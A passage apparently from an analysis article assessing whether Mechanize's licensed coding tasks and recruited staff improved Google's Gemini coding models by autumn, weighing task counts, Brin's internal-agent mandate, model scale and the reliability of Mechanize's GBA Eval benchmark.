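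New tasks can't have added much in that time. A dozen people each finishing one task a week from mid-August would have made about 100 by mid-October, and DeepSeek had used more than 24,000 coding tasks to train a single model. Mechanize's tasks were harder and probably more valuable individually, but 100 is still very few. The licence could have helped sooner, because Google might have been able to use the tasks Mechanize had already finished as soon as it signed. The recruits could also have improved Gemini without writing new tasks, for example by finding faults in graders Google was already using.

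Google also had its own coding effort, which began earlier and involved more people. The Decoder reported that Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved in it before the August reorganisation, when Kavukcuoglu was still DeepMind's chief technology officer. In a memo, Brin wrote that Google "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". He required every engineer working on Gemini to use the company's internal agents for complex jobs. Using the agents would have shown the engineers where they failed. If Google kept the records, it could also have gained thousands of examples of agents doing real work to use for training.

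The change from small models to large ones probably explains a good part of any improvement in coding since the summer. Google's summer Flash models were built to be cheap, and a new generation of large models would have beaten them even with the same training tasks.

Argon did worst on long, strictly graded programming jobs, the speciality of the staff who came from Mechanize. This is some evidence against their having made a large difference by October, though Argon may have been nearly finished when they arrived. Any effect is more likely to show in models that Google finished later, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else Google was doing that autumn.

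Google could settle the question by training two versions of a model, one with Mechanize's tasks and the recruits' changes and one without, and comparing them. Outsiders have to rely on benchmarks, and Mechanize's own GBA Eval is no longer much use because Besiroglu and Erdil helped to design it and know exactly how it grades an emulator. If a Gemini model scored well on it, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google had improved at long projects or had benefited from the recruits' knowledge of the test.
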